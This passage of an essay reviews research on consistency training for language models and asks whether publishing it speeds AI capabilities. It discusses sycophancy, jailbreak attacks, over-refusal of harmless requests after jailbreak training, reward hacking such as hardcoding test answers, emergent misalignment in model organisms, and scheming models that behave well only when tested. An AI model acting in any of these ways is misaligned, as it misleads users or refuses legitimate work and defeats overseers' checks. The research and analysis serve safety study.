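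Training against jailbreaks had a clearer downside. Bias-augmented training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The share of these requests it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Each set had only about 100 requests, and ordinary users rarely write requests like these. Irpan and colleagues found milder settings that caused fewer of these refusals. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

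The same model scored 85.4% on MMLU after the jailbreak training. If the test was set up the same way as in the sycophancy experiment, that is a loss of about five points. A company might accept that loss for safety, but no competitor would copy the method to make its model more capable.

### Training on the model's current responses

Bias-augmented training records the model's responses once, at the start. Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed responses tends to memorize their wording, and then does badly on cues it hasn't seen. In their on-policy version, the model writes a new response to the question with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the plain question and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. Training reduces

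log p(token | question with cue) − log p_teacher(token | plain question).

Suppose the model gives the user's wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05. Their log probabilities differ by log 12, or about 2.5, so training makes the model less likely to choose that answer. Where the model and the teacher agree, the difference is zero, so training has nothing to correct.

Han and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded responses reduced this to 11.2%, and the on-policy method reduced it to 8.1%.

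Their figures also show that the training didn't reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge, where a model chooses the same wrong answer even when nobody has suggested it. Subtracting the effect of the cue from the totals gives the rate of these errors, which averaged 5.7% both before training and after the on-policy method. These errors therefore make up most of the remaining 8.1%. Han and colleagues likewise report that accuracy rose on questions with a cue and stayed essentially unchanged on plain ones.

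The on-policy method also did less damage to other capabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning caused losses such as a 28-point drop on MATH-500, the set of competition problems. When used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy method kept them within about 7 points of the originals. Chua and Irpan found losses of only one or two points with much the same kind of ordinary fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues had filled half their training data with ordinary instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

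The phrase "Minimal Capability Degradation" in the paper's title fits the results for gpt-oss-20b but overstates those for Qwen3-8B. On-policy training against jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as far as ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered it to 57.4%. The same on-policy method lowered gpt-oss-20b's score only from 90.6% to 88.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 6.8%.

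Capabilities researchers already know the general technique. Han and colleagues adapted it from on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades a weaker one's attempts token by token. In a recent variant that improves reasoning, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher can see a worked solution. Han and colleagues kept this setup and replaced the worked solution with a question that has no cue, so developers who read their paper learn a new use for a technique that was already public.

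One of their experiments comes closer to general ability. They gave the teacher a safety fact, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to bring up such facts unprompted. They trained on topics such as medicines and chemicals and tested on others, including child safety. The on-policy method beat ordinary fine-tuning on two models and matched it on the third.

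This is a small-scale relative of Demski's belief propagation, because it trains a model to use what it knows in a context where it otherwise wouldn't. The procedure doesn't require the facts to be about safety, so a developer could put engineering rules in the teacher's prompt and might get a model that is better at engineering. The choice of data keeps the method narrow, and a developer can change that in an afternoon.

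### Other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) extended activation training to two more parts of the network. One version matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other matches the states of the units that process each token after the attention step. Averaged over five models, the attention version removed about 98% of the effect of a user's suggestion on held-out questions, and the other version removed about 81%. Some effects carried over to other faults. For example, bias-augmented training against jailbreaks alone cut one model's sycophancy by more than half.

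The models' general ability hardly changed. Gautam and colleagues gave each model 1,500 questions on arithmetic, common sense and popular misconceptions, and no average score changed by more than 1.3 points.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The two Gemma models scored the same to three decimal places after all 16 training runs, which is odd for models whose behavior had changed so much. Before training, the larger one solved only 39.8% of the grade-school word problems, while PaLM solved 56.5% on a single attempt in 2022. The test probably missed much of what these models could do, and it could have missed a small gain too.

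### Using agreement to draw out general ability

Other safety-motivated work uses consistency much more broadly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, wanted a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they let a model label its own training data and chose the labels that fit together best.

They give an example with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Logic requires exactly one true statement in each pair, which leaves four ways to label them, including one that approves of both lying and cheating. To choose among these, the method asks how well the model can predict each label from all the others. A model that has read a lot of human writing will find "honesty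 is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" easy to predict from each other, since both fit its idea of harmlessness. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of log p(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A search procedure starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions along the way, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

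The results came close to those from correct labels, and beat human ones:

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on correct labels | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to word problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | |
| Judging common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | |
| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 68.0% | | 65.5%, trained on human labels |
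| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 60%, people guessing themselves |

Wen and colleagues included the last task because models are much better at it than people. To compare their method with majority voting, they also trained the same Llama models on labels that GPT-4o had produced by voting over ten attempts. The models trained on those labels did worse on all four tasks, including by nine points on common misconceptions. Their method makes a model's answers to thousands of different questions fit together, which voting does not do.

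The researchers then tested the method on a commercial model. They had a version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Anthropic reports that in an earlier trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its preference models favored the assistant trained without human labels.

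How much capability this adds depends on the comparison. Without further training, the Llama models were often no better than chance at these judgments, so a rise to 77% or 91% looks enormous. But the method does slightly worse than training on correct labels, so for a developer that can get good labels, it mostly saves the cost of collecting them. It is most valuable where human labels are poor or don't exist, and there safety researchers who want to supervise superhuman models need it for the same reason as developers who want to build them.

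The method can't teach a model a concept it doesn't already have. When Wen and colleagues tried to train a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance, because its standard for a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Most of the method's effect came from mutual prediction. Logical consistency mainly prevented useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label.

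At least one leading developer has worked since 2025 on making a model's answers to different questions logically consistent, although it did so to produce training labels. A finished model trained on those labels could still contradict itself in its tournament forecasts.

### What these tests can miss

The evidence suggests that methods that only remove the effect of a cue add little or no general ability. B, from the earlier estimate for the whole field, should be well below 1 for someone who publishes such a method. It should be much higher for work like that of Wen and colleagues, which a capabilities team might have done for its own reasons.

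The tests are too imprecise to rule out small gains. MMLU scores in Irpan and colleagues' experiments have a margin of error of about one point either way. Han and colleagues' science test has only 198 questions, so its margin is about seven points. Neither test could detect a real improvement of half a point.

A bigger problem is that exams with plain questions leave out the situations in which cue invariance would help most. An agent working on a long task reads web pages, old comments and other people's guesses, many of them misleading. In Han and colleagues' tests, a wrong suggestion changed Qwen3-8B's answer about 10% of the time before training and 2.5% after. If an agent met ten such suggestions during a task, and each independently misled it at those rates, training would raise its chance of getting past all ten from about 34% to about 78%. Its score on the plain exam would stay the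 same.

That calculation is probably too favorable, since Chua and colleagues found that training on one kind of cue helped only partly with others. But none of the four groups that trained models to ignore cues tested them on long software projects or research tasks, which matter most for speeding up AI. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test programming or long documents. To show that a method is safe to publish, a researcher should run an agent test with misleading material in it, as well as the usual exams.

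Test scores also measure only one model after one round of training, but the effect on the pace of AI depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 86% of wrong suggestions before Irpan and colleagues trained it, and gained only about three points. The small open models, which had gone through less of this kind of work, gained around 12. A frontier developer in late 2026 has presumably done even more of it, and would have less to gain.

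### When avoiding a loss still helps a developer

A method that fixes a fault without lowering test scores adds no new ability, but it can make a product easier to release. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models directly for self-consistency, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update as a sign that sycophancy persists in commercial models. OpenAI has promised to treat such faults as a reason to delay a launch. A remedy that lowered a model's MMLU score by one point would let OpenAI launch on time, while one that lowered it by 20 points would force the company to choose between a sycophantic model, a weaker one and a delay.

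The newer methods also save developers work. Irpan and colleagues point out that a company using them doesn't have to rewrite its examples of good behavior each time its policies change, because the current model supplies new ones. They think bias-augmented training would be easier to use in production, since it needs no access to activations. Han and colleagues spent only about $50 on computing to train all three of their models against sycophancy with the on-policy method.

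An earlier launch brings in revenue and investment sooner, which is how ChatGPT seems to have sped up AI. It helps the company's internal research less, because staff can use a model while its release is on hold. The fix's low cost helps developers sell a model, and it also makes them more willing to apply the fix at all.

The commercial benefit depends on which cue the model is trained to ignore. An inexpensive fix for flattery can keep a launch from being delayed or cancelled. A fix for behaving differently during tests would rarely speed up a launch, and could delay one by revealing faults that the developer's pre-launch checks had missed.

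## Whether more consistency makes a model safer

Low cost and few side effects justify adopting a method only if it also makes models safer. Accepting faster AI development in return for more coherent AI, as Demski would, also makes sense only if coherence improves safety. Africa and Mani tested consistency training on 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault in order to test remedies. It made some faults rarer but tended to make sycophancy more common.

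### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani used seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave each organism one of four faults:

- Reward hacking. The model learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of working them out.
- Broad misalignment, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on risky financial advice, a model may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband.
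- A false shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive, so the model learned to treat the word itself as praise.
- Sycophancy. The model trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user had already found the right answer and the reply confirmed it. It then confirmed wrong answers too.

Each organism next went through consistency training. In five of the seven methods, the model writes its own training answers. In the first, it writes three answers and keeps the one it rates most probable. In the second, a small ranking model chooses among three answers that the model produced in different ways. In the third, the model keeps an answer only if it gives the same one when it reasons step by step or replies in a fixed data format. The fourth and fifth are the review-and-revise and self-scoring methods. Developers already use similar methods,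 since the training of some Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models included choosing the best of several samples. The remaining two methods, bias-augmented training and activation training, teach a model to ignore a cue.

Changes in the table are in percentage points. The share of runs covers all seven methods and all model sizes, but the average changes exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Average change, five self-labeling methods | Average change, activation | Average change, bias-augmented |
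|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| False shortcut | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Choosing among differently produced answers cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation was 28.6, and in about a fifth of runs reward hacking didn't fall. Review-and-revise training raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 16.8. A developer who tried one of these methods once could easily get the opposite of the average result.

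Africa and Mani's 25% figure for sycophancy counts only the runs in which the fault became rarer, so it doesn't distinguish runs with no change from runs in which the fault grew. Some organisms may already have been so sycophantic that they had little room to get worse. The average rise of 4.2 points suggests that the effect is real but modest.

The two cue-invariance methods produced the largest changes, but they seem to have damaged the models. Organisms trained with them averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while organisms trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may stop reward hacking because it is no longer able to do it. Chua and Irpan found changes of only a few points on ordinary exams when they used these methods to train models against sycophancy, so the damage probably came from how Africa and Mani set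 up the training. The drops of around 50 points in reward hacking are therefore poor evidence that cue invariance makes models safer.

### When the highest score goes to the worse answer

Several of these methods generate a few answers, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that the effect of this on misalignment depends on η(s), the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η(s) rises with s, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers makes misalignment more common, and even more so with a larger k, but if η(s) falls as s rises, misalignment becomes rarer.

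Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Flattery appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones, so 40% of all answers flatter the user. If the model writes two answers and keeps the better-scoring one, the winner has a high score three times in four. The rate of flattery among winners is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

The flattery rate is 57.5% with four answers to choose from, and it approaches 60% with many. If the flattery rates at the two scores were swapped, choosing between two answers would reduce flattery from 40% to 30%. If flattery were equally common at both scores, choosing would not affect how common it is.

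Training on majority votes can also strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it reinforced refusals where the model mostly refused harmful requests, and reinforced harmful answers where the model mostly complied.

Africa and Mani then found that their rule mostly didn't explain their results. They sorted answers into ten groups by score, and misalignment usually differed by less than 10 points between groups, so the choice of answer should have made little difference. When they generated only one answer per prompt, which left nothing to choose from, reward hacking fell about as much as with up to 16 answers, and sometimes more.

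Much of the effect seems to come from retraining the model on its own outputs. As a control, Africa and Mani had models write one answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely next word, and then trained the models on those answers without any scoring. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average, and broad misalignment fell in 80%, though by only 0.8 points. The full methods achieved similar reductions.

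Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points on average in the control but rose by 4 to 8 points under four of the five self-labeling methods. This suggests that scoring, filtering or revising answers encourages sycophancy. The evidence is thin, because only one method differed significantly from the control when Africa and Mani compared matching runs, and most of the methods also sampled answers more randomly than the control did.

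Nobody has fully explained why retraining on a model's own answers reduces reward hacking. The reduction doubled when half of the training answers came from an ordinary model of the same size, but almost disappeared when half came from a much larger and better model. Developers therefore can't assume that better answers make the training safer.

### Stable faults and unstable ones

Africa and Mani think the faults respond differently because some are more stable than others. Their sycophantic models kept producing the same pattern of agreement and praise, while their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. Training answers written by two models of different sizes differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training a model to be more consistent may remove a habit that varies between answers and strengthen one that is always the same.

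If so, reward hacking should become harder to remove as models get better at it, and there is some sign of this. In the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average, but broad misalignment fell every time, by 22 points. Africa and Mani had the resources for only one run for each combination of model, method and fault, and they call these results exploratory. The results are still a reason not to assume that a method that works on a small model will work on a large one.

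The organisms may also have been unusually easy to improve. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked each model 175 questions 20 times, choosing questions that were clear and mostly had high stakes or an obvious good answer. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

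H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

and e^H is the number of equally common positions that would give the same spread. For example, answers that split evenly between two positions give a value of 2. Leading commercial models averaged about 1.06, so they almost never contradicted themselves on these questions. A model organism that had learned to write insecure code scored about 2.4.

The insecure-code model gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another model organism had learned to answer as Adolf Hitler, but it was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. One of the least coherent model organisms learned reward hacking from the same collection of examples that Africa and Mani used.

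Graham and colleagues used a different base model, so their scores don't transfer directly. But if Africa and Mani's organisms were similarly incoherent, consistency training may have removed bad behavior that was already inconsistent. A commercial model with a settled bad aim might respond more like the sycophantic organisms. Researchers could test this by repeating the consistency training on more coherent models, since Graham and colleagues restored coherence in two organisms with political leanings by mixing harmless examples into the training data.

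### Why other studies reduced sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues used the same two cue-invariance methods and made models less sycophantic. According to Africa and Mani, the main difference is how the models behaved before training. Cue-invariance training only copies the way a model already behaves on plain questions.

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 5% of plain questions and to 40% of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Training it to ignore the suggestion could bring the 40% down towards 5%. If another model gets 80% of plain questions wrong and 85% of those with a suggestion, the same training could only bring the 85% down towards 80%. Irpan and colleagues started with models like the first. Africa and Mani deliberately made their models sycophantic, and say that the sycophancy often appeared in the answers the models were trained to copy.

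This explains why the training might not have helped, but not why sycophancy rose by 10 to 19 points. The plain question in Africa and Mani's example also contains no answer from the user to agree with. The loss of general ability may have contributed to the rise, because a model that can't do the arithmetic can't correct the user. The grading model also had to label each reply as agreeing or correcting, so it might have counted some confused replies as agreement.

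The effect of the other methods also depended on the starting model. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the five self-labeling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the version without instruction training, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions and respond to human preferences. Commercial models have all had this kind of training, so they are more like the second version.

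Gautam and colleagues, whose senior author is also Africa, found that cue-invariance training has benefits beyond sycophancy and ordinary jailbreaks. It helped against attacks that write the start of the model's reply, attacks that use examples in the prompt to give the model a harmful persona, and misalignment that appears only under certain conditions. A model with this conditional misalignment behaves well in some situations, so it can be trained to copy that behavior in others.

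### Random errors and systematic ones

Whether consistency makes future AI safer depends on how that AI will fail. Steadier behavior would prevent many failures if the AI mostly makes random mistakes, but it could also help an AI with a wrong aim achieve it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They did the research in Anthropic's fellows program and took their title from an earlier theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

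They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its squared error of 9 comes entirely from bias. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average squared error is still 9, but it comes entirely from variance. If it alternates between 1 and 5 when the right answer is 0, its average is 3, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13. Hägele and colleagues report variance as a share of total error, here 4/13, or about 31%. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of this split that works with probabilities.

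They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on exams, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. A larger share of the error was random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was random.

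The results for model size were mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and slightly more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

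Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The models they studied are now more than a year old, but if the prediction holds for stronger ones, consistency methods could prevent a large part of the danger.

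Averaging several answers reduces random error. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's error consists of 4 units of bias² and 6 of variance. Averaging six answers cuts the variance to 1 and the total error from 10 to 5, but raises bias's share of the error from 40% to 80%. Hägele and colleagues also point out that an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

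They still worry that the part of systematic error that can come from training a model towards the wrong objective will dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, which consistency training doesn't correct.

### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong contributor RobertM objected that this measure isn't coherence in the ordinary sense, because it gives the random share of a model's error and ignores how large the error is. A superintelligence that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its few tiny errors were random, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as very coherent. A commenter added that unpredictable behavior can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable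 player loses.

RobertM also thinks the experiments provide almost no evidence about scheming. A scheming AI would behave well during testing, so researchers might see only random errors. In the experiment with small models, the systematic error came from a lack of ability, and a model that can't find the lowest point doesn't necessarily have a different goal.

David Johnston partly defended the study in the comments. He argued that a very capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can reliably achieve that goal. Random failures are therefore some evidence that a system's abilities haven't advanced further than its alignment. But he thought the results were extremely weak evidence that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

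The study's authors accepted some of the criticism in their reply to RobertM. They agreed that they had overstated some implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* changes "incoherence", the word used in the conference abstract, to "error-incoherence" but keeps the prediction about industrial accidents.

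Graham and colleagues found a further problem in how the measure works on multiple-choice questions. It is roughly

answers that differ from the model's most common answer ÷ answers that are wrong.

If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine, one answer differs from its most common answer and one is wrong, so it scores 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, one answer still differs but eight are wrong, so it scores only 0.125. The score can therefore rise simply because a model gets more accurate. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, to the study's data for three families of models. On the hardest questions, all four showed less inconsistency in each family's largest model than in its smallest.

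That undermines the claim about model size much more than the finding about long reasoning. Models get fewer hard questions right, which alone would tend to lower the score, yet the score rose. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for that finding, which is that a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. And according to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different remedies.

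The study gives fairly good evidence that models in 2025 made more scattered errors when they reasoned for longer on tasks with known answers, but very little reason to expect that a more capable AI won't pursue a wrong goal.

### When steadiness helps a bad aim

Consistency helps most when a model usually does the right thing but sometimes slips. An agent that occasionally forgets an instruction, misreads a date or follows a misleading comment would cause fewer accidents if it always behaved as it usually does. Most failures that customers complain about are probably of this kind, and training that reduces them could also prevent some dangerous ones.

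More consistency can make a model less safe when its usual behavior is harmful. An agent that is slightly more reliable at each step is much more likely to finish a long task, including a harmful plan, and consistency training increases reliability whether the agent's aim is good or bad.

Consistency can also make a bad aim easier to find, because testers will notice an aim that appears in every conversation sooner than one that appears once in a thousand. That doesn't help if the model always behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere. Training it to ignore signs of a test could close this gap, but the result depends on which behavior the researcher copies. Copying its good behavior from tests to ordinary use would make it safer, if the change also applied outside the training examples. Copying its bad behavior into tests would at least expose the problem.

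Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, though they expect it to be one of the stable, goal-directed faults. Demski's hopes for coherence depend on how consistency affects scheming, since he accepts that a method mustn't make scheming much more likely. Until someone tests this, the evidence that consistency improves safety is strongest for models that already usually behave well.

Africa and Mani recommend dealing with stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then testing the model again afterward at the size the developer plans to release. A researcher who publishes a consistency method could do some of this work by reporting how the method affects models that already have such faults. Africa and Mani think frontier developers have probably seen these effects in their own tests, so publishing them mainly helps outsiders who want to check the developers' models.

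## How quickly published methods reach developers

Outsiders can't check Africa and Mani's guess that frontier developers have already seen these effects. They also can't check the estimate of how much time a paper gains for capabilities, because two of its three inputs, the chance that publication causes adoption and the lead time, depend on what happens inside companies. Nobody has measured either input for a consistency method. But some dates are known for a few methods, and they make some guesses more plausible than others.

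### From March 2024 to May 2026

On March 8, 2024, Chua and colleagues posted their paper on bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to answer as if a misleading cue weren't there. Almost 20 months later, in October 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their test of the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Han and colleagues at New York University published their on-policy version in May 2026.

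DeepMind may have been quicker than this suggests. Its researchers used a version of Gemini dated May 20, 2025, so they probably ran those experiments 14 to 20 months after the method came out. They may also have tried it on earlier models without reporting it. Anthropic didn't have to wait, because two of Chua's co-authors worked there.

A developer can test a method on a production model without using it in a product. In a LessWrong post about the work, Irpan and colleagues recommend the method as a way to simplify training, but don't say that Google uses it. They describe the usual remedy for sycophancy and jailbreaks as fine-tuning on a fixed set of example responses. If that was also usual at DeepMind, the method wasn't standard there a year and a half after publication, although it is cheap and easy to describe. This is some evidence that developers don't adopt every easy remedy within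 months, though other companies could have adopted the method quietly in the meantime.

Similar methods also existed already. Researchers had added random user opinions to questions and trained models to give the correct answer anyway. By 2020, others had trained networks to respond alike to an example and an altered copy of it. Chua and colleagues mainly changed the training target from the correct answer to the model's own. A developer worried about sycophancy in 2024 was therefore close to the same method, so the lead time could have been short even if adoption was slow.

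### Why slow adoption shortens the lead

Suppose that without the paper, a developer would start using its own version of a method after m months on average, with the same chance of getting there in every month. With the paper, it starts using the published method after a months, unless its own version comes first. The chance that its own version hasn't arrived by then is e^(−a/m). In that case the developer would have had to wait another m months on average, so the expected lead is

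m × e^(−a/m).

| Average wait without the paper | Expected lead if developers use the paper after 3 months | Expected lead if they use it after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21.2 months | 10.4 months |
| 12 months | 9.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 0.2 months |

The formula combines the chance that publication causes adoption with the lead time, for a developer that will certainly use the method eventually. A paper that goes unread for 20 months saves a quick developer less than a week. The high case in the earlier estimate assumes a 24-month lead and an 80% chance that the paper causes adoption. This requires a developer that would have taken two years by itself but picks up the paper within about five months. Some companies may fit that description, but those with the largest research teams probably don't.

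### The Hungry Hungry Hippos

Capabilities researchers can also take an idea from safety research and use it for another purpose. In 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed to the example of H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design from December 2022.

Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, n. H3 replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, and its computation grows as n log n. When the text grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, attention needs 100 times as much computation and H3 about 13 times as much.

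H3's designers credited Anthropic's interpretability research on induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They used it to sketch how a small attention model solves a memory task. Both papers date from 2022, so the idea reached a capabilities paper in less than a year. The paper on Hyena, a follow-up design, also thanks interpretability researchers for inspiration.

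The person who raised the case didn't expect either design to become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of it. H3 was part of the reason Lawrence Chan and Hobbhahn had begun discussing the question, but Chan didn't think it should change anyone's mind much. He knew of other capabilities papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He added that because so few such advances last, each case is weak evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

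Another commenter answered that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in safety, and that far more papers used it for capabilities. That is a fair reply to anyone who argues only from the absence of harm. But someone else pointed out that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may hardly help, while a single workable method can matter a great deal for a problem that has none.

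The expectation that H3 would lead nowhere now looks too confident. Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, reused part of H3's design, and Nvidia has since built Mamba layers into open-weight models, including one that Han and colleagues trained. But the interpretability paper probably deserves little of the credit. H3 is named after HiPPO, an earlier technique that started this line of state space models, so H3's designers already had a reason to work on them. The induction-heads research may have helped them find a good design sooner, perhaps by months.

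### From a prompt to reasoning models

People who oppose work on AI reasoning also point to "let's think step by step," a sentence said to have led to today's reasoning models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, May 2022) showed that adding it before the answer made models much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. The same sentence worked for very different tasks, without worked examples.

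Other researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples a few months earlier. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that their paper came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. So for a year and a half, no paper described this ability in a model that people could already use, though Conjecture thinks a small circle knew of it. The field was much smaller then, and researchers had less commercial reason to look for such abilities.

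OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, 28 months after Kojima's paper. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers cite Kojima's sentence and training on worked reasoning as earlier work, but object that such methods rely too much on examples written by people. Instead, they rewarded a model for correct final answers and for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly. During training, the model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

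DeepSeek's instructions still told the model to reason before it answered, as the old prompt had. In a LessWrong thread, *Re: "Let's think step by step"*, somebody asked whether a simple prompt had really ended up motivating a new class of models. Someone replied "more or less, yes," but added that the prompt works because it lets a model do more computation in sequence, not because of its particular wording. So the popular history is roughly right about the idea but gives the sentence too much credit. Without Kojima's paper, researchers would still have had the version with worked examples, and they would still have needed reinforcement learning to turn a prompting trick into a trained skill.

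DeepSeek's model learned to check its work and try other approaches without being directly trained to, because checking led to more correct answers. A safety researcher who proposed self-verification for mathematics in 2024 would probably have sped DeepSeek up very little, since the behavior was about to appear anyway.

Miles Turpin, one of Chua's co-authors, made a similar argument about an earlier paper on misleading chains of thought. Posting as miles, he wrote that the technique was "already incredibly hot," so he didn't think the paper was adding to the hype. He would have been more concerned if readers had concluded that the technique was a dead end, because he thought reasoning that people can read might be good for safety.

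### What developers keep to themselves

All these dates come from published work, and a developer may have used a method long before anyone published it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post from mid-2025, collects what current and former staff of three leading developers have said about this.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks is published. Both can be right, because the safety work French-Owen described was mainly on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Most consistency methods are closer to that practical work, so OpenAI may well have some that outsiders don't know about. Another former employee reported resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks, and a third said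 it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to former researchers, the company held back work that made its models look weak.

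Irpan and colleagues published anyway, less than six months after the date of the Gemini version they tested, and their paper showed that jailbreaks often worked on that version. DeepMind may not have considered the method strategic. Offering a remedy also made the paper easier to publish. If developers disclose problems mainly when they can also offer solutions, their papers will make consistency look closer to solved than it is.

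Anthropic seems more open. A researcher there said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not all of it. Another said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed the effort against the benefit. Lack of time probably explains most of the unpublished work at all three companies, as the post suggests. But the post also lists commercial motives, some of which apply well to consistency methods. For example, a company that had found a reliable way to stop reward hacking would have a more useful product and a reason not to share the method.

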